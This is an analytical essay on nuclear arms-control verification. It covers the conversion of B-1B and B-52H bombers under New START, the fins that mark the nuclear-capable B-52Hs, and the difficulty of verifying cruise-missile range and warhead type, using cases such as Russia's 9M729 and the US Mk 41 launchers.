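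Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (May 2026) announced that its engineers had completed a preliminary design review of the Load Adaptable Modular pylon. The pylon attaches to six hard points originally meant for the ALCM and could carry hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The company still has to complete a critical design review, modify aircraft, and run ground and flight tests.

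If the pylon enters service and regularly carries conventional weapons, a photograph of a B-1B with missiles under its fuselage will show only that the bomber is armed. The same photograph would once have been strong evidence of a violation. Inspectors could still check that the connectors inside the bays are missing, but satellite images would not show this.

Even a non-nuclear B-1B could complicate a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that long-range ballistic or boost-glide missiles on converted B-1Bs could "effectively circumvent New START's limits" and increase fears of a conventional attack on nuclear forces. A boost-glide missile accelerates with a rocket, then glides to its target. Carnegie proposed that a later treaty allow such weapons only on bombers that counted under its limits or on short-range tactical aircraft. Under that rule, a B-1B with the new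 pylon might have to be counted again because of its range and missiles, regardless of their warheads.

The duty to keep the B-1B non-nuclear ended when New START expired in February 2026. That spring, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed that the Air Force and US Strategic Command report by December on the "feasibility of restoring nuclear capability" to the aircraft (Wolfe 2026, *Boeing, USAF Conduct Preliminary Design Review of LAM Pylon for B-1B*). The report would list the structural, electronic and software changes needed and assess whether the B-1B could carry current and planned nuclear bombs and cruise missiles.

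## The B-52H: fins outside, wiring inside

The Air Force took every B-1B out of the nuclear count, so nobody had to tell a nuclear B-1B from a conventional one. But between 2015 and 2017 it converted only 41 of its B-52Hs to use only conventional weapons, and it left 46 able to use nuclear weapons as well. The two groups have the same airframe and engines, and many of them fly from the same bases.

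The conversions kept the United States within New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers, with a total of exactly 800. If the 41 converted bombers had still counted, the total would have been 841, and the Air Force or the Navy would have had to give up other launchers or bombers.

### Four steps out of the count

New START's Protocol let a country remove a nuclear bomber from the treaty's count in four steps. First, the country told the other government which features would distinguish a converted aircraft. Mechanics then converted the aircraft. Next, the country exhibited the first converted aircraft so that the other side's inspectors could compare it with those features. After that, inspectors visiting bomber bases could check that other converted aircraft matched the first and had stayed converted.

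The Protocol gave the owner three options for the physical change, according to *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers*, a Nautilus Institute study (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024). The owner could modify all the weapons bays and pylon attachment points, modify the launcher assemblies that hold and release the weapons, or devise its own procedure. Whichever it chose, the bomber had to end up incapable of using nuclear weapons.

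Governments listed distinguishing features under four headings: those observable from outside, those under the wings and fuselage, those of the weapons bay, and technical data for recognising the aircraft. An external feature could therefore be just a label, as long as some other change disabled the aircraft.

The Protocol's detailed instructions for exhibiting a converted bomber are for the B-1B. Scappatura and Tanter presume that the two governments applied them to the B-52H too. The instructions' literal wording covers another type only when a government converts all the nuclear bombers of that type, and the United States did not convert all its nuclear B-52Hs. But it did exhibit a first converted B-52H, so it seems to have followed much the same procedure.

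New START also gave every missile and bomber a "unique identifier". Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, recalled in her memoir that the two sides settled on the serial numbers they already used. Each side reported its weapons' numbers and notified the other when a weapon's status changed. The United States therefore told Russia which B-52Hs it had converted, and Russia only had to use inspectors and satellites to check that the list was accurate.

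In April 2014 the United States announced that it would convert 42 B-52Hs, 30 from the active fleet and 12 from storage. It exhibited the first on 10 September 2015 and finished the work by 1 March 2017, eleven months before the treaty's limits took effect. An accident destroyed one bomber in the meantime, which left 41 conversions. By 2024 the active fleet had 76 B-52Hs, of which 46 could use nuclear weapons and 30 could not. Another ten converted bombers were in storage in Arizona and could fly again if restored.

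### A switch, a box and some cables

The only public description of the work inside the aircraft comes from a complaint the Russian government sent to Washington in December 2018. According to the complaint, mechanics removed the code enabling switch for nuclear weapons and an interconnection box. They fitted an inhibitor plate, presumably to block the place where the switch had been. They also removed the cable connectors that served nuclear weapons and capped the loose bundles of wire.

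Judging by its name, the switch let the crew send a weapon the code that unlocks it. As Pavel Podvig understood it, a bomber conversion mainly concerns the socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment in the aircraft. Without that connection, a B-52H could still carry a nuclear cruise missile under its wing, but the crew could not arm it.

These changes were closely related to the mission that the treaty limited. If it worked as the United States said, the B-52H conversion ruled out all nuclear weapons, whereas the B-1B features in START I's Annex G concerned only cruise missiles.

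The conversion also left the outside of the aircraft almost unchanged. The Air Force wanted the converted bombers for conventional missions, so it could not close their bomb bays or remove their pylons. A conventional missile can hang from the same pylon as a nuclear one. The permitted mission differed from the limited one by an electrical signal, which a satellite cannot photograph.

Scappatura and Tanter call the changes in the weapons bay, pylons and launchers functionally related observable differences (FRODs). That stretches the SALT II definition, because a missing box would be visible to an inspector but not to a satellite.

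### The fins

On the outside, nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a pair of small triangular fins that the converted ones lack. Each fin is about 30 cm long and sticks out horizontally from a blister on the side of the rear fuselage, several metres in front of the tail. Hans Kristensen named them "New START fins".

The fins are reportedly inactive antennas from old jamming equipment. They may well be the "elephant ear" antennas that, according to AirVectors, the Air Force added to B-52Hs in the 1980s to mark those it had equipped for cruise missiles. Both are described as being on the rear fuselage and linked to jamming. If they are the same parts, the Air Force did not have to design a new mark, because every B-52H already had the old one and mechanics only had to remove it from the converted aircraft.

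The fins are only an externally observable difference (EOD), because removing a dead antenna does not affect a bomber's ability to use nuclear weapons. Scappatura and Tanter make the same point by calling the fins a "non-FROD".

Accounts differ on what happened to the fins on converted aircraft. Kristensen wrote to Scappatura and Tanter that a bomber has lost its nuclear role when its fins are "removed and relocated to the lower part of the fuselage", while Scappatura and Tanter treat the fins as absent. In both accounts the fins are gone from their original position, and Scappatura and Tanter's photographs support this. Aircraft 60-0059, photographed on Guam in November 2023, has a fin halfway up the right side of the rear fuselage. On 61-0021, photographed in September 2022, the same spot is bare. Anyone who knew where to look would not mistake a lower fin for one in the original position,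 though the lower fin would be hard to see from above.

### The view from orbit

A fin covers only two or three pixels in a military satellite's picture, and it is harder to see because it tapers to a point. But it projects sideways from the fuselage where neither the wing nor the tailplane covers it, so from above it should appear as a small bump on an otherwise smooth outline, against the concrete of the parking area.

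An analyst with several sharp pictures of the same aircraft could probably tell whether the notch was there, but could not tell from a single picture taken through haze or at a steep slant from the wrong side.

The fins mark the B-52Hs that count, so an analyst who misses them in a blurred picture would mistake a nuclear-capable bomber for a converted one. That mistake favours the owner. Under SALT II's type rule, by contrast, an aircraft stayed in the count if the picture was blurred. The strakelets on the B-52G had the same weakness as the fins. An owner who wanted to cheat could also restore a converted bomber's wiring and leave the fins off.

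The serial numbers didn't help from orbit either. The Air Force paints the last three digits large on the sides of the tail so that people on the ground can read them from several hundred metres away, but a satellite looks down on the tail's upper edge.

Analysts could not tell the two kinds of B-52H apart by where they were parked, either. According to the list in the Nautilus study, Barksdale in Louisiana had 22 nuclear-capable B-52Hs and 25 converted ones in 2024, while Minot in North Dakota had 21 nuclear-capable and five converted. The other three were nuclear-capable test aircraft at Edwards in California. START I kept the Soviet Tu-95RTs away from heavy bombers, but the two kinds of B-52H shared a base at Barksdale, and some shared a squadron.

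### Sorting the fleet by photograph

The fins are far easier to see from the ground. Scappatura and Tanter used them to classify every active B-52H from photographs that others had already posted online. Some were publicity pictures from the American and allied governments, and many came from aviation enthusiasts, who photograph aircraft at air shows and from outside airfield fences.

For each bomber they looked for one main photograph that clearly showed whether the fin was there, and at least one more to confirm it. They then rated their confidence by the main photograph's date, the evidence for that date, and whether they could read the aircraft's number.

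| Confidence | Date of photograph | Evidence for the date | Number on aircraft | Active bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | After 5 February 2018 | Camera data or an official source | Legible | 75 |
| Moderate | 1 March 2017 to 5 February 2018 | Camera data or an official source | Legible | 0 |
| Low | After 1 March 2017 | Neither | Legible | 1 |
| Very low | After 1 March 2017 | Any | Not legible | 0 |
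| None | Earlier or unknown, or no clear view of the fin | Any | Any | 0 |

The dates mark the end of the conversions and the day the treaty's limits took effect. Before 1 March 2017, a bomber with fins might still have been waiting to be converted. The authors gave less weight to pictures from the following eleven months because only an American announcement showed that the work was complete.

The authors put 46 of the 76 bombers in the nuclear-capable group and 30 in the conventional one. Only one bomber, 60-0018, received a low rating. A photograph dated November 2022 clearly shows its fin, but the file had no camera data to confirm the date, and they could not find a suitable second picture.

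The ratings measure only how sure one can be that a particular aircraft had a fin on a particular date. All 76 classifications also depend on the premise that a fin means nuclear capability. Kristensen acknowledged that he knew of no public document that states this explicitly, and he relied on what Air Force officials had told him on several occasions.

The results give some reason to trust the officials. The split of 46 and 30 matches the one the United States declared, which would be an odd coincidence if the fins had nothing to do with the treaty. The match is not a blind test, because the authors knew the declared totals in advance and resolved a considerable number of disagreements with an earlier list by the aviation writer Jon Lake. But the pattern across units also looks deliberate, since 16 of the 17 aircraft they place in the 307th Bomb Wing, a reserve unit at Barksdale, have no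 fins.

The method can correct the public record. In March 2023 a Voice of America correspondent reported that a "nuclear-capable B-52" had exercised with South Korean forces over the Yellow Sea. Kristensen saw in the South Korean defence ministry's video that the aircraft was 60-0025 and had no fins, and pointed out that it was one of the converted bombers. That October, 60-0021, which does have fins, landed at Cheongju in South Korea.

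Scappatura and Tanter wrote mainly for countries that host American bombers. Australia is preparing an air base at Tindal, in its far north, for up to six B-52Hs at a time. The United States neither confirms nor denies that any of its aircraft has nuclear weapons on board, and in 2023 the Australian foreign minister, Penny Wong, would not even say whether the visiting bombers would be able to carry them. They argue that secrecy about the bombers' capability protects nothing, since the United States had already given Russia the same information under the treaty. The argument is strong, because an enthusiast can photograph the distinguishing mark through a fence.

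Such photographs could also have given Russia some of the information it lost when inspections stopped in March 2020. They show the outside of the bomber better than a satellite can, but they depend on the Air Force letting people take them and continuing to paint numbers on its aircraft. They also don't show the wiring, which Russia had complained about.

### What the inspectors could not confirm

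Russian inspectors examined the first converted B-52H at the exhibition in September 2015. According to Russia, they could not verify that the American changes had made the bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons. Russia made this complaint public on 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect.

Russia gave the December 2018 paper to the American government and to members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and The Wall Street Journal published it the next month. The paper went further, concluding that bombers converted by this procedure "cannot be excluded from the aggregate numbers" under the treaty. Counting those bombers and the 56 disabled Trident tubes, which Russia also disputed, would have put the American total at 897, above the limit of 800.

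An inspector can see that a submarine tube has no gas generator, but in a B-52H he sees only a blank plate and some capped wires. To know that these prevent the crew from arming a nuclear weapon, he has to rely on his host's explanation of what the missing parts did and why no other part can do the same job.

The treaty gave inspectors no way to find out. They could bring measuring tapes, torches, pocket calculators, tamper-proof seals and radiation detectors, and their hosts supplied cameras and satellite positioning receivers, but none of these can trace a circuit. Radiation detectors can help show whether a weapon is present, but not whether an aircraft could use one. Scappatura and Tanter conclude that the negotiators never meant inspectors to test how electronic equipment worked, and expect the same difficulty in any later treaty that relies on changes to such equipment.

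Even if a demonstration on one aircraft had succeeded, Russia would have had to trust that the Air Force had done the same work on the other 40. Inspectors could check a sample of those aircraft at the bases with the same simple tools.

The American government has not published a detailed answer about the bombers. Podvig reported only the government's general argument, which it also made about the Trident tubes, that a conversion could be reversible as long as Russia could inspect it. By May 2019 he had concluded that the American procedures were "in perfect compliance with the letter of the agreement", but he still thought that Russia "has a point".

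The American position addresses the complaint that the changes could be reversed better than it addresses the inspectors' uncertainty about what they have seen. The right to inspect an aircraft every year is of little use if inspectors are just as unsure after each visit. The United States could have offered more, such as a circuit diagram or a test with a dummy weapon, but either might have revealed how it arms its warheads.

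Russia's behaviour suggests that it did not think the bombers were a serious danger. In the December 2018 paper it said it could consider an American offer of political commitments at cabinet level, as part of a wider settlement, even though such commitments would have left the bombers' wiring unchanged. Podvig inferred that Russia mostly wanted the United States to take its concerns seriously, but by May 2019 the offer no longer stood. Scappatura and Tanter blame the Trump administration's apparent failure to take the complaint seriously enough. Most of the exchanges were confidential, so that judgement may be too harsh or too kind.

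The United States also had little reason to cheat. Its 46 nuclear-capable bombers could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles each, or 920 in total, but the Air Force had only about 500 missiles for them, enough to fill about 25 bombers. Secretly rewiring a converted bomber would have added an aircraft that the Air Force had no missiles to arm.

### What it costs to go back

The B-52H conversion was very weak on *Reversal cost*. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports an Air Force estimate that it could restore nuclear capability to about 30 bombers for $4.5 million, or about $150,000 per aircraft. In the early 1980s, the Air Force expected to pay more than twice as much per aircraft, without adjusting for inflation, just to put strakelets on its B-52Hs.

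Brian Knight, an official in the Air Force's B-52 programme office, called the work "relatively easy". Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, thought that the necessary wiring was probably still in place and that mechanics could reinstall the parts they had removed. He described the option to restore the bombers as a hedge against an uncertain future.

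Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, disagreed about the price. He said in 2024 that restoration "would cost a great deal of money", on top of the expense of keeping the B-52 flying until 2050. He and the Air Force may have been counting different costs, since the Air Force's figure seems to cover parts and labour on the aircraft. A bomber also needs crews with nuclear training, and more than half of the converted aircraft in the active fleet belong to a reserve wing. But those extra costs would fall on the force as a whole, and Russia could not have relied on them as part of the conversion.

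Like the cost, the time needed to restore the bombers offered little protection. The Air Force converted 41 of them in under 18 months, or more than two a month. If restoring them takes about as long, it could finish 30 in a little over a year, and a handful in weeks. Mechanics could do all of the work out of sight, in hangars the aircraft already use for ordinary maintenance, and the bombers would come out looking the same.

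The ten bombers in storage sit outdoors in the Arizona desert, where satellite images can show how many there are and when one leaves. The Air Force spent 19 months making one stored B-52H fit to fly before it returned to service in 2016, and 22 months on another that returned in 2021. Storage therefore keeps a bomber from its mission for well over a year, in plain view, which the wiring changes could not do. But these ten aircraft left the New START count only because the Air Force had converted them too.

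### Does the law require it?

In 2024 Congress began to prepare for the end of New START. That June, the House added an amendment to its annual defence bill requiring the Air Force to make its conventional B-52Hs nuclear-capable again once the treaty expired. The Senate's version also directed the Air Force to restore nuclear capability to the whole fleet. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the country had to be ready for a world without treaty limits.

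President Joe Biden signed the final law on 23 December 2024. Accounts of the relevant part, section 1626, conflict. The introduction to *After New START* refers to a "Congressionally-mandated reconversion", but the essay itself says that the section gives the Secretary of the Air Force authority to restore the bombers and leaves the decision to the administration. *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, from the defence news site TWZ, also says that the law did not compel the Air Force to act.

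In the text of the section quoted by Scappatura and Tanter, the process must start "not later than 30 days after the expiration" of the treaty, and the work must end by 31 December 2029. TWZ wrote that the law gave no indication of how long the work would take, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Most plausibly, the deadlines bind the Air Force only if the administration decides to go ahead. If so, Congress turned the requirement in the June bills into permission but kept the timetable.

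It is also unclear whether the law covers the ten bombers in storage. The nuclear-capable B-52H fleet would grow from 46 to 76 with only the 30 active bombers, or to 86 with the stored ones as well. The following year's defence law, which Donald Trump signed in December 2025, contains nothing on the subject, so section 1626 presumably still stands.

### The treaty runs out

According to the Congressional Research Service, the two governments had extended New START by five years in February 2021. The treaty allowed only one extension. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea. In January 2026 he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026.

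Putin's offer would not have helped Russia verify the bombers, because it covered the limits but not inspections or data exchanges. Russia would have had to accept an American statement that the 30 aircraft were still conventional, without being able to look inside them.

General Thomas Bussiere, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said in June 2025 that his command was ready to provide more capacity if ordered. After the treaty expired, a command spokesperson told TWZ that it could make the entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President", but would not comment on the force's posture. TWZ reported at the time that the government had set out no specific plan to enlarge the arsenal. If the administration chose to use section 1626, the Air Force had until 7 March to begin.

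Restoring the 30 bombers would raise the fleet's capacity from 920 cruise missiles to 1,520. Scappatura and Tanter call this a substantial expansion of American nuclear delivery capacity. That is true of the aircraft, but the Air Force still has only about 500 of the missiles, and it now authorises no other nuclear weapon for the B-52. For now, the 30 extra bombers would let it spread the same missiles over more aircraft and bases, making them harder to destroy on the ground. The number of warheads could rise later, because the Air Force is developing a new cruise missile, the AGM-181A, for the B-52 and its next bomber, the B-21.

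The outward signs could disappear as well. In 2023 the Air Force began removing tail numbers from some of its transport aircraft, and Russian media showed Tu-95MS bombers with numbers that were blurred or matched no known aircraft. If the Air Force also removed tail numbers from the B-52H, an observer could still see whether a bomber had fins but not tell which bomber it was, so changes to an individual aircraft would be very hard to follow. Since the treaty expired, nothing has obliged the Air Force to put fins back on a converted B-52H when it restores the wiring.

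## Cruise missiles, whose range and warhead do not show

Cruise missiles are harder to monitor than bombers. The wiring that separates a nuclear B-52H from a conventional one is hidden inside the aircraft, but analysts can at least see and count the bombers. Treaties have limited cruise missiles by range and by whether they carry nuclear warheads, and engineers can change both without altering a missile's outline.

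### Why the outline tells so little

A cruise missile's range follows the same formula as an airliner's, which engineers call the Breguet equation:

range = K × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight with empty tanks)

K combines the missile's speed, engine efficiency and lift-to-drag ratio. Of these, only the lift-to-drag ratio depends mainly on the missile's outside shape. The rest of the formula depends on how much of the launch weight is fuel.

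Suppose a missile weighs 1,500 kg at launch, including 300 kg of fuel, and can fly 600 km. Engineers replace its conventional warhead with a nuclear one that is 200 kg lighter, and use the weight and space for fuel. The missile still weighs 1,500 kg, but its range grows by a factor of

ln(1,500 ÷ 1,000) ÷ ln(1,500 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.405 ÷ 0.223 ≈ 1.8,

to nearly 1,100 km. A photograph would show no change.

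The American Tomahawk had to fit into a submarine's torpedo tube, which fixed its width at 53 cm and its length at about 6.2 m. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, reported that the US Navy wanted a conventional version to attack ships up to 740 km away, while the Pentagon wanted a nuclear version to hit targets on land up to 3,700 km away. He thought these versions, and those launched from aircraft and from the ground, might all look identical from outside.

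A test flight shows that a cruise missile can fly at least that far, but not how much further it could go. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviet Union had flown an air-launched cruise missile about 1,200 km. A missile that flies only 500 km in a test may have a longer range, because its owner may have half filled the tank or ended the flight early.

The launching platform does not reveal a cruise missile's range either. In January 1976 the United States proposed range limits of about 480 km for cruise missiles launched from the ground, 1,900 km for those launched from the sea and 2,400 km for those launched from the air. Huisken pointed out that nobody could have verified these limits if the same missile was used for all three. The number of missiles deployed was also uncertain. The US Navy planned to put two or three nuclear cruise missiles on each attack submarine,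 but Soviet planners could never rule out a full load of more than twenty. Some American officials saw this uncertainty as an advantage, because it might force the Soviet Union to spend heavily on defences against missiles the submarines did not carry.

### SALT II's 600 km line

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), classified cruise missiles by type. If any missile of a type could fly more than 600 km, every missile of that type counted as long-range, and a single test flight beyond 600 km was enough to prove it. Shorter-range missiles were exempt only if they were "distinguishable on the basis of externally observable design features" from the long-range types. Otherwise, every bomber equipped for them would have counted as a cruise missile carrier.

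The required feature did not have to limit the missile's range, so it was closer to an EOD than to a FROD. A differently shaped tail might have been enough. A government could then have put a larger fuel tank inside its "short-range" missile, and analysts could not have proved the longer range as long as it never flew the missile past 600 km. The main protection was that few air forces would want to rely on a weapon they had never tested at full range.

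The negotiators also had to agree on what "range" meant, because a cruise missile often takes a winding route around hills and air defences. At one stage they discussed a 2,500 km limit for ALCMs. The United States wanted this to mean the straight-line distance to the target, and according to Huisken the Pentagon asked for 3,750 km of actual flight to allow for detours. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, eventually dropped the upper limit and reportedly said, "You can fly your cruise missile around the world if you like." For the 600 km threshold, the treaty measured the whole flight path, as traced on the Earth's surface, until the missile ran out of fuel. That definition is precise, but it depends on how much fuel the tank holds, which a satellite cannot see.

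SALT II avoided the question of warheads by treating conventional and nuclear cruise missiles alike. In 1977 the United States had proposed a definition that would eventually have let aircraft other than heavy bombers carry long-range conventional cruise missiles without counting under the ceiling of 1,320. It dropped the proposal in December 1978 because American officials had decided that the option was not worth the risk that the Soviet Union would arm its Backfire bombers with nuclear missiles disguised as conventional ones.

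Pilotless aircraft used for reconnaissance or as targets raised a similar problem, since mechanics might quickly fit them with warheads. Gromyko insisted that the range limits cover these aircraft too. In the final text, unarmed ones did not count as cruise missiles if externally observable design features distinguished them. Neither side could convert them into long-range cruise missiles, or convert long-range cruise missiles into unarmed pilotless aircraft.

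Until the end of 1981, a protocol to the treaty would have barred both sides from deploying ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with a range over 600 km, but it would have let them test prototypes to any distance. A government could therefore have tested a long-range design, then deployed missiles that looked the same and claimed that their range was shorter. Neither the treaty nor the protocol entered into force.

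### START I's cut-off date

START I, the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, did distinguish between nuclear and non-nuclear long-range air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs). Under Article III, if any missile of a type had first flown from a heavy bomber by 31 December 1988, the whole type counted as nuclear. A type that first flew later was exempt if it was non-nuclear and "distinguishable" from nuclear ALCMs. If inspectors and satellites could not tell it apart, it counted as nuclear too.

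Analysts could check the date against their own records of flight tests. The date also prevented either government from fitting conventional warheads to an old nuclear type, such as the American AGM-86B or AGM-129, and claiming the exemption for it. An air force that wanted exempt missiles had to start with a new type. Designing that type to look different from the beginning costs much less than altering hundreds of finished weapons.

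The exemption could spare a bomber the high warhead count that START I assigned to carriers of nuclear ALCMs. But the article did not require the missile to be designed so that a nuclear warhead could not be fitted. An analyst could identify a missile's type from the outside but still had to trust the owner about what was in it.

### Russia's 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 removed the need to tell nuclear warheads from conventional ones, but it still depended on knowing a missile's range and how its owner would launch it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. A ground-launched missile that flew 490 km was still legal, and so was a naval missile that flew 2,000 km. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control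 Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. For several years Russia denied that the missile existed. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate in 2019 that Russia had acknowledged the missile in late 2017 but said it could not reach the prohibited ranges (*The Future of Arms Control Post-Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

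Under an exception in the treaty, SIPRI explains, either side could test a missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy that missile at sea or on aircraft. The United States alleged that Russia had first flown the 9M729 to a prohibited range from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight would have looked legal by itself. To prove a violation, American analysts had to show that the same type of missile had made both flights, and Russia was also developing a naval cruise missile, the Kalibr, that it could legally test over long distances.

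On 23 January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés and journalists to an exhibition park outside Moscow. A Russian Defence Ministry text in the Polygon Journal's *Russian Defence Ministry briefs military attaches with presentation of 9M729 missile* lists the exhibits as a launcher, the canister used to transport and fire the 9M729, and the canister of an older missile, the 9M728, whose legality was not in dispute. The Americans did not attend, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*.

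Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile and artillery forces, said the 9M729 was 53 cm longer than the 9M728 because it had a more powerful warhead and a new control system. The added weight had cut the range from 490 km to 480 km, TASS reported. A cutaway diagram showed almost the same engine, fuel tank and fuel system in both missiles.

The explanation is physically possible, since extra weight without extra fuel does shorten a missile's range. But the additional length could also have held fuel. If the missile is about as wide as a Tomahawk, 53 cm of it could hold nearly 120 litres, or about 95 kg, of fuel. That much extra fuel would increase the range of the 1,500 kg missile in the example above by about a quarter, enough to take a missile from 490 km to more than 600 km. The 9M729's real weights are not public, so this is not an estimate of its actual range,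 but it does show that a closed canister of the stated length is compatible with either side's account.

Thompson had rejected a display a week earlier, after talks in Geneva. She said in AFP's *US slams Russia over missile treaty* (2019) that it "doesn't tell me how far that missile can fly". She also objected to a test flight run by Russia, saying in NTD's *US Rejects Russia’s ‘Proof’ of Compliance With Arms Treaty* that Russia would control the result "when you go and select the missile and you select the fuel". She was right on both points. A 480 km flight with a tank Russia had filled would have been no better evidence than the canister. The United States had proposed a "verifiable" test of its own, but she gave no details.

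Pavel Podvig thought the briefing nevertheless put pressure on the American side. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), he drew attention to Matveyevsky's statement that every test of a surface-to-surface missile at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental missiles, had stayed below the treaty's limit. His statement directly contradicted the American account, so Podvig wanted the United States to say which part was false. Podvig also noticed that Russia's table of tests left out naval missiles, and it was unclear whether Matveyevsky's statement covered them. One of Podvig's readers suggested a better display, with the 9M728, the 9M729 and the Kalibr side by side, out of their canisters.

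That would have helped show which missiles shared parts, but not how far any of them had flown. The best evidence was the American record of the test flights, which the United States shared with its allies and, it said, with Russia. All the NATO allies supported the American decision to withdraw. Russia had denied for years that the missile existed, which made its later assurances less credible. But outsiders have not seen the tracking data, so they cannot check the central claim.

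The new launcher was more useful to an analyst than the missile. It carried four 9M729s, while the older launcher carried two 9M728s. If satellites could tell the launchers apart, analysts could count the disputed weapons without knowing their range. The United States was demanding that Russia destroy every 9M729 and its launchers. A visible difference between the launchers would have made that easier to check than a promise to keep the missile's range under 500 km. Russia refused, both governments suspended the INF Treaty in February 2019, and it lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

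### The Mk 41 launchers

Russia, in turn, accused the United States of violating the INF Treaty with its missile defence sites, one already built in Romania and another under construction in Poland. Both used the Mk 41, a block of vertical cells that American warships use to fire many kinds of missile, including Tomahawks. The treaty banned launchers for intermediate-range cruise missiles as well as the missiles themselves, and Russia argued that a Mk 41 on land was such a launcher even if it held only defensive interceptors.

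American officials replied that the sites lacked the software and supporting equipment to fire a Tomahawk. They said the system "does not have an offensive ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile capability". If so, a legal launcher differed from an illegal one in its software and electronics, as with the converted B-52Hs, and Russian satellites could see only the cells.

A physical barrier would have been hard to devise. Shortening the cells, as New START allowed for submarine tubes, would not have worked. The interceptors at these sites are about 6.5 m long, slightly longer than a Tomahawk with its booster, so a cell too short for the Tomahawk would also have been too short for the interceptor.

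On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, the United States fired a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk more than 500 km. The launcher was a Mk 41 configured differently from the one in Romania, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile*. Vladimir Putin told his security council that "the fact of the violation is evident, and impossible to dispute".

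The test showed that a Mk 41 could launch a Tomahawk from land once engineers had given it the right equipment. It did not show that the launchers in Romania had that equipment, and Russia had never accused the United States of firing a cruise missile from there. The American case against the 9M729 was stronger in this respect because it rested on alleged flights. But the test did support the more modest Russian complaint that the basic launcher could fire both interceptors and cruise missiles, and that the United States could remove the remaining obstacles. Under a type rule like the one SALT II applied to missile silos, a single such launch could have made every land-based Mk 41 count as a cruise missile launcher, unless the two configurations were visibly different.

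The two disputes might have been the basis for a trade. AFP reported that Russia had offered to let Americans inspect the 9M729 if it could inspect American systems, and Thompson presented this condition as a fault in the offer. An inspection in Romania could have confirmed that certain equipment was absent that day, but it would have left Russia with the same doubts as its inspections of the B-52H.

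### Should a state show which weapons are nuclear?

Parties to a treaty need to know what a weapon can do so that they can count it. In a crisis, an opponent also wants to know what the weapon is carrying. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that a state can mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) or a nuclear weapon for a conventional one (a false negative). He argues that mistakes made before launch are probably more dangerous than mistakes about missiles already in flight, which have been the subject of most of the debate, because mistakes before launch can last for weeks instead of minutes. That gives leaders time to respond with measures short of a nuclear strike, which they are more likely to use.

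The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 included a serious false negative. The Soviet Union had sent about eighty nuclear-armed coastal defence cruise missiles to Cuba. American intelligence saw the missiles but judged them to be conventional, and the US military planned its invasion on that basis. If the invasion had gone ahead, Soviet forces could have used the missiles against American ships or the naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

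A more recent false positive involved the B-1B. The United States flew these bombers near North Korea in 2017 to send a conventional warning, six years after the Air Force finished removing their nuclear equipment. North Korea called one of the exercises a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". Its government may have known that the bombers no longer carried nuclear weapons and made the claim for effect. But North Korea had no right to inspect the aircraft, so it could not check for the welded sleeves and missing connectors that reassured Russian inspectors, and the bomber looked the same from a distance as it always had.

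When analysts cannot tell whether a weapon is nuclear, leaders tend to assume that it is. American officials did so in 1962 with two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba, on little direct evidence. A treaty's type rule rests on the same presumption. An overcount under SALT II might have forced a country to give up some launchers, but an overcount in a crisis may lead its opponent to put nuclear forces on alert.

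Acton's main historical example of that danger is the American nuclear alert of October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. American sensors had picked up radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter bound for Egypt, and the CIA at first thought the ship was probably carrying nuclear warheads. The agency began to withdraw that judgement within days, and the detector later proved unreliable. The case shows that a false positive can contribute to an alert, but it is weaker evidence for visible markings, because the mistake came from a faulty detector and the alert was also meant to deter Moscow from sending troops.

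The 9M729 could cause the opposite problem. Acton imagines NATO losing a war with Russia and wrongly believing that the 9M729s facing it carry nuclear warheads. If NATO also thinks that Russia is very unlikely to use nuclear weapons, it may decide not to attack the missiles. Russia could then use them to do heavy damage with conventional warheads, and NATO would come under pressure to escalate.

He proposes that the United States, China and Russia tell each other whether each type of missile and aircraft is nuclear, conventional or capable of both. They could also privately discuss any observable differences between the nuclear and conventional versions. For example, even identical missiles may travel with different support vehicles, and an analyst who knew this could look for the vehicles instead of trying to see inside the missile.

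An enemy could use the same information to decide which missiles to destroy first. Acton accepts that China and Russia may fear this, and thinks such talks might have to be part of wider arms control that reassures both countries that their nuclear forces are safe. China has a further reason to hesitate, because an American commander may hold back from striking its conventional missiles if some of them might be nuclear. China keeps its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, which should help an observer tell them apart, but their deployment areas may overlap. Li Bin and Tong Zhao, two Chinese scholars whom Acton cites, believe that Beijing did not set out to mix the two forces but is finding the mixture potentially useful.

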